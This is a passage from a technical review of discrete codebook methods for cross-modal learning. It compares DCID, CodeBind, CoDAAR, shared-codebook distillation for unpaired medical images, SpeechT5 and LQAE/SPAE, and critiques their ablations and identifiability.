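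The most common version pretrains on 40,000 clips from VGGSound-AVEL. Each clip in the AVE test contains one event. Clips in the AVVP test contain several events, which may overlap, and each segment is scored separately. Of the other two tests, one transfers a classifier from AVE to AVVP, and the other transfers a classifier between the videos of one collection and the sounds of another. Each of the four tests runs in both directions, giving eight scores. The table shows results for models pretrained on audio, video and text, including two successors to DCID.

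| System | AVE, video to audio | AVE, audio to video | AVVP, video to audio | AVVP, audio to video | Mean of eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code matching | 46.3 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 49.5 |
| DCID | 54.1 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 71.0 | 59.6 |
| Hierarchical (H-DCID) | 49.0 | 54.4 | 74.1 | 88.0 | 63.2 |
| Semantic residual (SRCID) | 49.2 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 85.6 | 62.2 |

On AVE, a DCID classifier scores 64.8 when trained and tested on video and 65.8 when trained and tested on audio. Training on one modality and testing on the other lowers the score by about 11 points.

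This pretraining does use concept labels, because the text descriptions are made from each clip's event label. Without any text, DCID averages 57.4 on the four AVE and AVVP scores, compared with 39.1 for code matching. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Multimodal Unified Discrete Representation through Training-Free Codebook Optimization*, also tested an intermediate system that adds DCID's information terms to code matching, and it averages 50.2. Stronger encoders probably don't explain these gains, since the group ran the competing methods itself and took input features from the same ready-made networks. But the intermediate system adds both the separation and the prediction task, so its 11-point gain over code matching can't be credited to either one alone.

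### Splitting the remainder again

If a video shows a woman and a dog but only the woman is audible, DCID is likely to treat the dog as specific to the video and put its content into z̄, so a classifier that works on codes never receives it. The hierarchical version, H-DCID, passes z̄ through a second pair of encoders, which divide it again into a shared and a specific part. The new shared part gets its own codebook. The second layer starts training only after the first has separated its content.

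Huang, Wang and Xia (2024), in *Semantic Residual for Multimodal Unified Discrete Representation*, present almost the same arrangement by analogy with residual quantisation. In residual quantisation the second code is a numerical correction, but in their method, SRCID, it comes from a separate encoding of the leftover content, and they argue that it can have a meaning of its own. H-DCID and SRCID have identical scores on all eight tests when only the first layer is used, so they are probably versions of one design.

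The second layer helps on AVVP, where a segment can contain several events, and slightly hurts on AVE, where each clip has only one label and a minor event is noise. The largest gain over DCID is 17 points, for an H-DCID classifier trained on AVVP audio and tested on video. That classifier scores 88.0 on video but only 73.9 on audio, the modality it learned from. The video half of the test is probably easier under this measure, so the gain may be weak evidence that the codes align better.

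The group also improved results without retraining by keeping only the 128 of each code's 256 dimensions that best distinguish the codes from one another. This raised DCID's mean from 59.6 to 61.3 and H-DCID's from 63.2 to 64.0.

Finer quantisation did not help the codes transfer between modalities. With four residual stages, DCID's average on the modality it trained on rose from 73.3 to 78.3, but its cross-modal average stayed at 59.5. With finite scalar quantisation, the same-modality average rose to 80.6 and the cross-modal average fell to 52.7. Two of the eight cross-modal scores behind that last figure match plain DCID's to the decimal, which may be a copying error. The average of the other six fell from 58.2 to 49.0. A finer code can store more of a picture, but some of the added detail has no counterpart in the sound.

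The codes also seem to capture the kind of event far better than the particular example. In a search through 500 picture–caption pairs, DCID ranked the correct match first 0.5% of the time and SRCID 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The pretraining text was made from event labels, so it provided little training signal for distinguishing one dog from another.

### Adding modalities through text

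DCID needs recordings that contain every modality at once, which become rare as the number of modalities grows. A bridging modality avoids this problem. For example, text paired with video in one collection and with audio in another can link the two, even if no video comes with its sound. Xia and colleagues trained COMET, the continual version, first on 30,251 video–text pairs, then on 33,055 audio–text pairs, and finally on 31,783 image–text pairs, with no access at each stage to the data from earlier ones.

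At the start of each new stage, COMET copies the old codebook and adds new codes for content that earlier data lacked. It maps the text in each new pair to the old codes and uses that sequence as a stand-in for a third modality in the prediction task. This trains the network to align the new modality with the codes used for text in earlier stages. Another part of the network mixes small adapter layers, some shared by all modalities and some specific to one. A penalty discourages changes to parameters that mattered in earlier stages.

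On six video–audio tests, COMET raised DCID's average from 20.9 to 24.4 after the second stage and from 23.7 to 26.0 after the third, but in one direction of the transfer from AVE to AVVP, the third-stage score fell from 33.9 to 29.0. Removing the stand-in modality lowered the second-stage average to 22.1, and removing the adapters lowered it to 23.1.

The bridge works, but far less well than training on direct pairs. After two stages, COMET scores 25.3 and 20.0 on the two directions of AVE, while DCID scores 47.7 and 52.3 when it trains on video with its own sound and no text. Some of that gap may come from the training data, since DCID's training set, VGGSound-AVEL, consists of clips of audible events, much like AVE.

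### CodeBind: a shared codebook and a specific one

CodeBind, from Chen and colleagues, uses both images and text as bridges and adapts existing encoders. It starts from ImageBind or ViT-Lens, two models that place several modalities in a common continuous space. The image and text encoders stay frozen. For a new modality, such as depth scans, CodeBind trains the last layers of the encoder and adds two projections, one for a shared vector and one for a modality-specific vector. Text has only a shared vector, on the assumption that a description contains nothing specific to text.

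CodeBind splits the shared vector of 1,024 numbers into 128 pieces of eight and replaces each piece with the nearest of 1,024 codes. This compositional quantisation resembles product quantisation, except that all the pieces of a vector use the same codebook. It uses 1,280 bits for each shared vector, whereas a single choice among 1,024 codes would use ten. Each modality other than text also has a codebook of 256 codes for its specific vector.

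A contrastive loss brings the quantised shared vectors of true pairs together. A second term trains the model to rebuild the input from the shared and specific vectors combined, and a third penalises the squared inner product of the two. This penalty is weaker than a limit on mutual information, because the vectors (s, 0) and (0, s) have an inner product of zero even though either one determines the other. The separation was incomplete, as simple classifiers predicted an image's category about as well from the specific vector as from the shared one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to real correlations, such as polar bears appearing against snow, but the loss also allows both vectors to hold the same information.

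To add depth as a modality, CodeBind needs depth scans paired with images and text, but not with sounds. In most of the training, the text is a category name, so CodeBind also uses concept labels. It covers nine modalities but has no single codebook for all of them. Each new modality gets its own "shared" codebook, which it shares only with images and text, so codes with the same number in the audio and depth codebooks have no defined relation.

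CodeBind outperformed ImageBind in every reported comparison, sometimes by a large margin. For example, it scored 33.1% to ImageBind's 18.4% when using brain recordings to classify the kind of image a person was viewing. Tests of CodeBind's components help show where these gains come from. NYU-D and SUN-D contain indoor depth scans, and FLIR_v2 contains thermal images.

| Version | NYU-D | SUN-D | FLIR_v2 |
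|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 54.0 | 35.1 | 46.6 |
| Separation and reconstruction, no codebook | 54.1 | 39.7 | 94.5 |
| Codebook only | 57.6 | 46.9 | 80.5 |
| Codebook and separation | 56.7 | 45.3 | 97.7 |
| All three | 59.3 | 45.7 | 97.2 |
| Shared codebook with one code per vector | 48.5 | 40.7 | 81.1 |

Nearly all of the gain on thermal images appears without a codebook, but on depth scans the codebook contributes more than the separation. This is some evidence that discrete codes help, but only very fine-grained ones. With one code per vector, accuracy on NYU-D falls below ImageBind's, and on SUN-D and FLIR_v2 it rises steadily as the vectors are split into smaller pieces. The table also has no row for ImageBind with further training but neither a codebook nor a separation. Its first row repeats ImageBind's original scores, while the other versions were trained further.

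The choice of encoder matters more on these depth scans. ViT-Lens without CodeBind scores 68.5 on NYU-D and 52.2 on SUN-D, well above the scores for ImageBind with CodeBind. Adding CodeBind to ViT-Lens raises its scores to 71.1 and 54.8.

### CoDAAR: separate codebooks with matching numbers

Sen, Younis and Ahmadi argue against a shared codebook in *Cross-Modal-Domain Generalization Through Semantically Aligned Discrete Representations* (2026). Video activations vary more than audio ones, so in their view the shared codes shift towards video content and represent sound poorly. Their system, CoDAAR, gives video, audio and text separate codebooks of 800 codes each and trains codes with the same number to have the same meaning. If code 12 stands for barking in the video codebook, it should also stand for barking in the audio codebook, although the two vectors may differ.

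CoDAAR keeps DCID's prediction task and applies code matching to the code numbers. It updates each video code with a running average that gives a weight of 0.6 to the video vectors that selected the code and 0.2 each to the audio and text vectors from the same time steps. The audio and text codebooks follow the same rule.

A further step pulls the three codes with the same number towards one another. The text code moves first, to the average of all three. The audio code then moves to the average of itself, the video code and the updated text code. The video code moves last, to the average of itself and the two updated codes. If text, audio and video start at 0, 3 and 9 on a line, they move to 4, 5.33 and 6.11. A second round would leave them less than half a unit apart. Alone, this step would soon merge the codebooks, so any remaining differences depend on the running averages, which pull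 each code back towards its own modality.

Each modality's decoder receives the codes of all three modalities and a projection of its own modality's original features. Coat colour can therefore reach the decoder outside the codes, as it does in DCID, but there is no mutual-information penalty or other loss to keep shared content out of the projection.

CoDAAR needs clips whose video and audio are synchronised, because its running average combines vectors from the same moment. The three-modality version also needs text, which again comes from event labels. CoDAAR has no way to link modalities that never occur together.

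Sen and colleagues removed the components one at a time and trained without text. The figures are averages of the four AVE and AVVP scores.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.3 |
| Without code matching | 56.8 |
| Without the time-matched running average | 55.5 |
| Without the prediction task | 46.1 |
| Without the step that pulls same-number codes together | 15.2 |

The collapse in the last row shows that separate codebooks need something to keep their numbering consistent, but not that they are better than a shared codebook, which doesn't have this problem. DCID, which uses a single codebook, averages 57.4 in the same setting. CoDAAR scores within a point of that without DCID's mutual-information penalty, but it loses 12 points without the prediction task. Of DCID's two ideas, learning to predict one modality from another therefore probably matters more for transfer.

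With text, CoDAAR averages 62.8 on these four scores and DCID averages 60.9. Sen and colleagues call their results state of the art, but their comparison omits H-DCID and SRCID, which average 66.4 and 65.3 after pretraining on the same collection at the same size. DCID's four scores are identical in the papers, so the figures look comparable. CoDAAR's advantage over DCID is clearer with 90,000 clips. Both systems do worse than with 40,000, but CoDAAR's average falls only to 60.7, while DCID's falls to 55.6.

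### What is known about single codes

None of these transfer scores shows that a code has a meaning a person could state. The classifier receives each code's vector, so it can succeed even when a bark and a picture of a barking dog select different codes with nearby vectors. In CoDAAR, the two modalities use different vectors by design.

In *Enhancing Multimodal Unified Representations for Cross Modal Generalization*, the later version of the H-DCID paper, Huang, Xia and colleagues nevertheless present interpretability as the reason for using discrete codes. Checks on the codes mostly measure which modalities use them. For COMET, Xia and colleagues coloured each code by how many of video, audio and text activate it. Most codes responded to at least two modalities, while plain DCID left many codes unused or tied to one.

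Chen and colleagues come closest to examining what the codes mean. They plotted how often images and depth scans of each type of room use the 20 most frequent shared codes. The patterns for the two modalities look similar within a room type and differ between types. This links groups of codes to categories, but nobody tried to name a code or removed one to see what changed. Naming a single CodeBind code would also explain very little, because each code fills only one of the 128 places in a vector. The main CoDAAR paper reports no test of individual codes.

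## Aligning unpaired collections through their code distributions

DCID, CodeBind and CoDAAR learn from examples that each contain two or more modalities. Hospitals rarely have such data. An archive of CT scans and an archive of chest X-rays usually come from different patients, so no scan has a matching X-ray. A training method can still measure how often each collection uses each code, overall or within each labelled class, and push the two sets of frequencies to match.

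### What code frequencies leave open

Suppose each archive holds equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, and every image uses a single code. The CT encoder gives healthy patients code 1 and diseased patients code 2, while the X-ray encoder does the opposite. Both archives then use the codes with overall frequencies of (0.5, 0.5). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies is

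KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) = 0.5 log 1 + 0.5 log 1 = 0

so a loss that compares overall usage is at its minimum even though every class is mismatched.

With class labels, we can detect the mistake by comparing the code distributions within each class. Among healthy patients, the CT archive has the code distribution (1, 0) and the X-ray archive has (0, 1), so the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. The error is also 2 among diseased patients, so the average over the classes is 2, while the correct matching would give zero.

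If each modality uses its K codes equally often, all K! one-to-one matchings between the two sets of codes fit the overall usage equally well. There are 6 such matchings for three codes, 3,628,800 for ten, and a number with 507 digits for 256.

Unequal frequencies rule out some of these matchings. If 70% of the patients in both archives are healthy, the swapped codes have frequencies of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and the divergence is 0.34. But this only helps if the archives have the same mix of classes. If 70% of the CT patients and 30% of the X-ray patients are healthy, the correct matching has a divergence of 0.34 and the swapped one has zero, so training would favour the wrong matching.

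Continuous maps between collections have the same problem. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) gives the example of translating handwritten digits into rotated ones, where methods that only match distributions turned a 7 into a different rotated digit. The cause is a measure-preserving automorphism, a rearrangement of the data that leaves its distribution unchanged. The paper's central claim is that one aligned pair is enough to identify the correct map. With K equally used codes and no other structure, one known pair would still leave (K − 1)! ways to match the rest, so such a result must depend on further structure in the data or the map.

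Labels remove more of the ambiguity. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) builds on a proof that matching the distributions of two subgroups can identify the map, provided that the subgroups differ enough. The same reasoning applies to codes. Suppose four codes have frequencies (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) in one class and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) in an equally common class. Each code then has an overall frequency of 0.25, so all 24 matchings fit the overall frequencies. Only one also fits the frequencies within each class, because no two codes have the same pair of frequencies. If codes 1 and 2 were equally common in diseased patients and absent in healthy ones, swapping them would leave the frequencies in both classes unchanged. One code might stand for early disease and the other for late disease, but the labels couldn't show which was which. Other constraints can come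 from the distances between codes or from relations between concepts learned by a language model.

### Shared Semantic Codebook Distillation

*Shared Semantic Codebook Distillation for Unpaired Cross-Modal Medical Classification* (Imans, Bui and colleagues, July 2026) compares code use both overall and by class. It does this to help a network that processes a cheap type of image learn from one that processes an expensive type. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns partly from a trained teacher network. Usually both networks receive the same input and the student copies the teacher's output, but here they receive images of different patients in different modalities.

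The group tested two combinations. In one, the teacher processes optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina, and the student processes fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. In the other, the teacher processes CT scans and the student processes chest X-rays. The images are unpaired, but every training image in both modalities has a class label, which the class-wise loss depends on.

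The group first trains the teacher on its own labelled scans and then freezes it. The teacher and student each turn an image into 2,048 numbers, which a small projection network reduces to 128. The student's projection is trained, but the teacher's keeps its random initial values so that the codes have a fixed distribution to follow. Imans and colleagues expect a random projection to keep most of the class structure that the teacher has learned.

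Each projected vector then gets a soft assignment to 256 codes, with a temperature of 0.1. The assignment uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, instead of distance. With just two codes, at similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The full training loss for the student is

L = L_label + 0.5 KL(p̄_T ‖ p̄_S) + 0.5 (1/C) Σ_c ‖p̄_Sᶜ − p̄_Tᶜ‖² − 0.05 H(p̄_S)

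L_label trains the student to classify its own images. The averages p̄_T and p̄_S describe code use in separate batches of 32 teacher images and 32 student images, and p̄_Tᶜ and p̄_Sᶜ describe it within class c. C is the number of classes compared, and H is the entropy, −Σ p log p. The last term helps prevent codebook collapse.

Each code is a moving average, with a decay of 0.99, of the vectors nearest to it from both modalities. For the first three passes through the data, only this average and L_label are active. After training, the group discards the teacher, the projections and the codebook. The remaining classifier uses the student's 2,048 numbers and no codes, so even a perfectly readable codebook would not directly explain a diagnosis.

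The parts of this loss do not all favour the same matching. In the held-out retinal images, dry macular degeneration accounts for 2% of the OCT scans but 16% of the fundus photographs, while epiretinal membrane accounts for 12% of the scans and 2% of the photographs. If each of the six classes had one code and both networks used it correctly, the overall divergence would still be about 0.25, and the student could lower it by misusing codes. The entropy term pushes towards equal use of the codes, and overall frequencies give the least information about the matching when use is equal. Matching diseases therefore depends mostly on the class-wise loss.

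That loss is also weak in practice. It skips any class with fewer than two images in either batch. If the training batches have the same mix as the held-out images, the loss includes retinal vein occlusion on only about 7% of steps. The squared error also shrinks when a class spreads over many codes. If each modality uses 20 codes equally often for a disease, with no codes in common, the error is 40 × (1/20)² = 0.1, compared with 2 in the example with one code per class.

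### Results on eye and chest images

Imans and colleagues measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs. Each run used new initial parameters and a new split of the patients into training and test sets.

| Method | OCT to fundus, 6 classes | CT to chest X-ray, 2 classes |
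|---|---|---|
| Teacher, on its own modality | 88.0 ± 2.6 | 98.9 ± 0.1 |
| Student alone | 64.5 ± 3.0 | 73.8 ± 0.9 |
| Matching one overall teacher average | 66.3 ± 1.9 | 72.8 ± 0.7 |
| Matching a teacher average per class | 65.5 ± 2.1 | 74.7 ± 1.5 |
| FDDM | 66.2 ± 2.6 | 74.4 ± 1.9 |
| Shared codebook, full loss | 70.2 ± 1.6 | 76.3 ± 1.3 |
| Without the overall loss | 68.6 ± 2.1 | 74.4 ± 3.5 |
| Without the class-wise loss | 69.3 ± 1.2 | 75.8 ± 1.4 |
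| Without the entropy term | 68.2 ± 1.8 | 76.6 ± 1.0 |

The shared codebook raises the student's score by 5.7 points on the retinal task and 2.5 on the chest task. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard errors of these gains are about 2.0 and 0.9 points, so the gains are probably real, although three runs is a small sample. The lead over the other distillation methods is less certain on the chest task, where matching class averages comes within 1.6 points. The group also ran FDDM, an earlier method that aligns class averages of OCT and fundus images in a continuous space, with its original loss weights, but tuned those of the two simpler methods.

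The gains close 24.3% of the gap between student and teacher on the retinal task and 10.0% on the chest task. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the teacher was scored on different patients and, in the chest task, on a dataset that may define pneumonia differently. Some of the gap may be impossible to close, since a fundus photograph doesn't show the retinal layers that an OCT scan does.

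### Shared meaning or regularisation

The student may have improved because the teacher's codes gave it information about each disease. Alternatively, the additional losses may have acted as regularisation, reducing overfitting regardless of what the teacher had learned.

The ablations somewhat favour regularisation as the explanation for the gains. Without the class-wise loss, the only term that directly requires a disease to use the same codes in both modalities, 4.8 of the 5.7 points gained remain on the retinal task and 2.0 of the 2.5 on the chest task. Removing the entropy term, which doesn't involve the teacher, lowers retinal performance the most, by 2.0 points. It doesn't lower chest performance, which Imans and colleagues attribute to the lower risk of collapse with only two classes. This evidence isn't decisive, because the retinal ablations differ from the full system by only 0.9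 to 2.0 points, about the same as the spread between runs. The entropy term may also help indirectly, by keeping enough codes in use for the other losses to work.

The AUC scores show the same pattern. AUC measures how reliably a classifier ranks images of a class above other images, regardless of the decision threshold. On the retinal task, it rose only from 90.2 to 90.7, and matching class averages did better, at 91.2. Much of the gain in macro-F1 may therefore come from better-placed decision boundaries rather than better separation of the diseases. On the chest task, AUC rose from 80.8 to 82.9 with the full loss but reached 83.9 without the class-wise loss.

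Imans and colleagues also compared the average code distributions of each class across modalities, using held-out images.

| Class | Teacher images | Student images | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal retina | 432 | 450 | 0.759 ± 0.042 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 451 | 445 | 0.765 ± 0.076 |
| Dry macular degeneration | 28 | 204 | 0.799 ± 0.187 |
| Epiretinal membrane | 149 | 29 | 0.662 ± 0.081 |
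| Retinal vein occlusion | 25 | 67 | 0.652 ± 0.293 |
| Wet macular degeneration | 150 | 63 | 0.600 ± 0.114 |
| Normal chest | 745 | 200 | 0.490 ± 0.142 |
| Pneumonia | 715 | 110 | 0.547 ± 0.095 |

The cosine similarity of two code distributions can't be negative, because probabilities are never negative. The consistently positive values are therefore not good evidence that the two modalities' code use is related, although the group interprets them that way. Better evidence would be a higher similarity for the same disease than for different ones, but the paper doesn't report similarities between different diseases, and they could be just as high. For example, if healthy CT scans used three codes with frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and diseased X-rays used them with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the similarity would be 0.97 because both use the same code half the time. For the chest task, comparing normal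 CT scans with pneumonia X-rays would directly check for the swap.

A stronger test would be to mismatch the classes, for example by pulling fundus photographs of vein occlusion towards the codes of OCT scans of another disease. If shared meaning causes the gain, most of the gain should then disappear. An untrained teacher would show how much of the gain depends on what the teacher learned, and a run with only the entropy term would show how much needs no teacher. The paper's ablations include none of these runs.

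Similar controls have changed how distillation is interpreted. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, some with the teacher's output replaced by an equal probability for every class. This uninformative target frequently produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss. Some students did come to resemble their teachers, but often more in their mistakes than in their correct answers. The entropy term in the shared codebook method also pushes towards an even spread, but it acts on code use averaged over a batch rather than on each prediction.

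A codebook can also carry information even if its individual codes mean nothing. In *You Don't Need Aligned Representations* (Etcibasi and Cinbis, 2026), teacher and student networks compare each image with 500 fixed random vectors, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities. The method outperformed OFA, which learns its projections, by up to 7.98% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. Random vectors work as reference points because inputs that the teacher represents similarly also have similar patterns of similarity to those vectors. However, both networks receive the same images, so the matching is known from the start. Testing the medical system with random, frozen codes would show whether its learned codes contribute anything that random ones don't.

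### SpeechT5 and matching without labels

*SpeechT5* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) pretrained a single network on 960 hours of English speech and 400 million sentences of text, with no transcripts linking them. The network learns to fill in hidden stretches of speech and text. The two modalities share an encoder and decoder, but each has its own small input and output networks.

A shared quantiser between the encoder and the decoder uses two codebooks of 100 codes each, giving 10,000 combinations. At each training step, the network replaces a random 10% of the encoder's outputs with their nearest codes, so the decoder has to work with a mixture of continuous vectors and codes shared by speech and text. A diversity loss, (1/K) Σ pₖ log pₖ, encourages equal use of the codes. This loss is at its minimum whenever both modalities use every code equally often, regardless of which spoken and written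 words share codes. It can therefore encourage speech and text to use the same codes, but any alignment between a spoken word and its written form has to come from the rest of the training.

The ablation removes the mixing and the diversity loss together. After further training on 100 hours of transcribed speech, the full system had a word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) of 4.4% on clean recordings and 10.7% on harder ones. Without them, the rates were 4.6% and 11.3%. The main results list 10.4% instead of 10.7% for the full system on the harder recordings, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Removing text pretraining had a larger effect, raising the rates to 5.4% and 12.8%.

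Ao and colleagues attribute the benefit to learned alignment between speech and text. But the joint method also raised accuracy at identifying speakers from 95.54% to 96.49%, and written sentences contain no information about who is speaking in a recording. Swapping 10% of the vectors for codes also adds noise, which can help a network for reasons unrelated to alignment. Ao and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by testing a version with separate codebooks for speech and text, or by counting how often a spoken word and its written form select the same code, but the paper includes neither.

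*SpeechUT* (2022) connects speech and text through discrete units that have their own encoder. *token2vec* (2022) trained on unpaired speech units and phonemes and found that their vectors overlapped more as training went on, but deferred the question of how they align. *TESSP* (2022) reports that its model had difficulty learning a shared representation from unpaired data alone, and added paired examples.

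*Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition Without Pronunciation Models* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that unpaired speech and text can be matched. The researchers adapted SpeechT5's quantiser. They estimated where each spoken word begins and ends, assigned each word to one of 1,024 clusters, and trained a small shared network to fill in gaps in sequences of clusters and sequences of written words. During training, they passed a random 30% of the encoder's outputs through the shared quantiser. To recognise speech, they fed in spoken clusters and read the result from the text output.

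Word order can determine a matching when overall word frequencies can't. Suppose every sentence in the text is "dogs bark". The two words are equally common, so swapping them leaves the overall frequencies unchanged, but the output becomes "bark dogs". At each position, the frequency of each word now differs by 1 between the text and the output, so the absolute differences add up to 2 per position, or 4 in total. An earlier method that Ni and colleagues used as a baseline minimises these differences, along with differences in how often two words occur a fixed distance apart.

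With the same estimated word boundaries, the baseline reached a word error rate of 31.91% and the shared network reached 26.51%. Retraining a larger speech model on the network's own transcripts lowered the rate to 20.68%. With the true word boundaries, the rate fell to 12.99%. This dependence on boundaries is consistent with theory. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026) describes the general problem as ill-posed but cites a proof that the correct mapping becomes identifiable if the syllable boundaries are known and the language meets mild conditions. In *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition*, Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues (2026) derive two conditions for success and a bound on the error.

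Ni and colleagues also report a cross-modal word purity of 0.831. They clustered the network's internal vectors for speech, assigned its vectors for written words to those clusters, and labelled each cluster with its most common written word. These labels were correct 83.1% of the time. Like overall code frequencies, purity cannot show whether written words are matched to the right spoken words. It would not change if every written "dog" fell in the cluster for spoken "cat" and every written "cat" in the cluster for spoken "dog". The word error rate is better evidence, because a swapped word counts as an error.

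The experiment was also easier than a real unpaired task. The text was the transcripts of the same recordings with the pairing removed, so the word statistics of speech and text matched exactly. The group removed all but the 1,024 most common words from both, and used some paired data to choose which version of the network to keep. It did not test a version without the shared quantiser, so the codebook's contribution is unknown. Before the retraining step, errors on the rarest words outnumbered their occurrences when the vocabulary was enlarged to 2,048 and 4,096 words. This is expected of a method that relies on word statistics, since a word that occurs only a few times provides little to match.

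## Using a language model's vocabulary as the codebook

In the systems described so far, training determines what each code means, and a person has to work out the meaning afterwards. Using a language model's vocabulary as the codebook seems to avoid that work. The model stores a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), and an image network can use those vectors as its codes. Each code then has a name, and an image becomes a sequence of tokens.

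A code isn't necessarily interpretable just because it is a word. The name "river" helps a reader only if the network uses that code for rivers, or for something a person would associate with rivers. If the network uses it for the texture of a dog's coat, the name is misleading, and a number would be safer.

### The Language Quantized AutoEncoder

The Language Quantized AutoEncoder (LQAE), which Liu and colleagues trained on ImageNet photographs without captions, changes the VQ-VAE in two ways. First, it uses RoBERTa's fixed word vectors as the codebook. The encoder divides a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and computes a vector for each patch, which the lookup replaces with the nearest word vector. Because the word vectors are fixed, the loss needs no codebook term.

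LQAE also puts a frozen copy of RoBERTa itself, which was trained to fill in hidden words in text, between the lookup and the decoder. LQAE hides a random share of the 256 words, and RoBERTa fills the gaps. The decoder then rebuilds the photograph from RoBERTa's output vectors instead of the original word vectors. This step is meant to push the encoder towards words that resemble ordinary text, because RoBERTa should fill the gaps better in such text. Models like RoBERTa usually train with 15% of the words hidden, but LQAE worked best with about half hidden.

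The full loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h − sg[z]‖² − α log p(z | z_m)

where h is the encoder's output, z is the sequence of chosen words and z_m is the same sequence with some words hidden. The first two terms are the VQ-VAE's reconstruction and commitment terms, and the third rewards word strings that RoBERTa can guess from the visible words. The paper prints the third term with a plus sign, but that would reward strings RoBERTa can't guess, so the minus sign is presumably what Liu and colleagues used. They set β to 0.005 and α to 0.001. Training changes only the encoder and the decoder.

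### Classifying images from the word strings

To test whether the strings carry usable information, the group gave them to GPT-3.5, a text-only language model. Each prompt contained the strings and class names of a few example photographs, followed by the string for a new photograph, whose class name GPT-3.5 had to write. The scores below are accuracies averaged over seven types of prompt, which differed in the number of examples, how often each example appeared and whether the prompt began with an instruction.

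| System | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| LQAE with GPT-3.5 | 53.97 | 29.04 |
| Frozen | 51.3 | 26.26 |
| LQAE with a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 | 46.55 | 22.80 |
| LQAE trained with an untrained language model | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| VQ-VAE codes renamed as RoBERTa words | 3.24 | 0.00 |
| Photographs drawn with text characters | 4.59 | 0 |

Picking one of the class names at random would score 50% with two classes and 20% with five. Several systems score far below this because the language model can write anything, and only the correct class name counts. With no instruction and one example per class, LQAE scored 1.5% on two classes. Adding an instruction raised this to 35.2%, and showing the same examples a second time raised it to 68.5%, although the repetition added no information about the photographs. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether the language model follows the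 format of the task.

The main comparison is with Frozen, an earlier system that trained an image encoder on three million captioned images to supply input to a fixed language model. LQAE outperforms Frozen without any captions, but it uses a much larger language model, which Liu and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters, compared with about six billion for Frozen's. With a language model of similar size, LQAE trails Frozen by 4.8 points on two classes and 3.5 on five. The experiment shows that training without image-caption pairs can come close to training with them.

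Accuracy nearly disappears when an untrained language model replaces RoBERTa. LQAE therefore needs a trained language model, but this result doesn't show what the model contributes, because a random network may simply stop the encoder from learning good codes. The comparison with renamed VQ-VAE codes is more informative. Those codes carry information about the photographs, but each is named with an arbitrary word, and GPT-3.5 could hardly use them. Its accuracy with LQAE must therefore depend on something in LQAE's choice of words. One likely explanation is that LQAE tends to give similar patches words with similar vectors, while arbitrary renaming gives them unrelated words.

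The loss term that makes the strings easier for RoBERTa to predict contributed little. Without it, LQAE still scored 52.45% and 28.51%. Raising its weight from 0.001 to 1 lowered the scores to 40.45% and 20.93%.

### Why the words need not describe the picture

The sample strings in the paper are mostly surnames, place names, years and fragments of words. One repeats the name "Jarrett" many times. Liu and colleagues say that people can't interpret these strings, even though GPT-3.5 can classify images from them. They didn't test that claim about people with readers, but judging from the samples, it is almost certainly right.

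The loss permits this because none of its terms compares the photograph with what the words mean. The reconstruction term compares the photograph with its rebuilt version, the commitment term compares the encoder's output with the chosen word vectors, and the language term compares the words with one another. As with unpaired archives, swapped names can fit equally well. If the encoder uses "river" for dogs and "dog" for rivers, the decoder can learn to draw a dog for "river" and a river for "dog". The language term would also be low if the code for every photograph of a dog were a fluent sentence about rivers.

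The fixed word vectors do add a constraint. Similar images can get related words even when every word is wrong. For example, if an image of one dog gets "river", an image of a similar dog may get "stream". A language model that sees a few labelled strings in its prompt can learn that strings about water go with the label "dog". A person who reads a single string would be misled, because they have only the ordinary meanings of the words.

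### SPAE: using CLIP to choose the words

*SPAE* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also uses a language model's fixed vocabulary but adds a loss term that compares each word with the image. For each training image, the image–text model CLIP scores how well every word in the vocabulary fits, and SPAE rescales the scores linearly so that the worst word gets 0 and the best gets 1. Training then moves the encoder's output towards the vectors of words chosen at random from those that score above a threshold.

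SPAE arranges its words in a pyramid. An image of 128 by 128 pixels gets six layers of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 256 words. The threshold falls from 0.98 in the top layer to 0.80 in the fifth, and the sixth has no CLIP term. The top layers can therefore hold words for the image's subject, while the lower layers are freer to record details of its appearance.

Residual quantisation, the usual way to add layers, works poorly with a fixed vocabulary. In the earlier example, it left (−0.1, 0.2) for the second code, and there may be no word vector near such a short vector. SPAE averages the chosen word vectors instead of adding them. After choosing (1, 0), it looks for a word near (0.8, 0.4), because the average of those two points is the original vector, (0.9, 0.2). Since (0.8, 0.4) is about as long as the original vector, there is more likely to be a word vector near it.

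The group tested the parts of the system by having a language model classify images given one example per class. Lower scores are better for both FID and rFID.

| Version | Words per image | Accuracy, five classes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned codebook | 256 | 19.6 | 5.48 |
| Fixed vocabulary | 256 | 19.5 | 7.44 |
| Fixed vocabulary with the CLIP term | 256 | 46.2 | 5.17 |
| SPAE, top two layers | 5 | 64.2 | – |
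| SPAE, top three layers | 21 | 65.1 | – |
| SPAE, top five layers | 341 | 46.3 | 9.49 |
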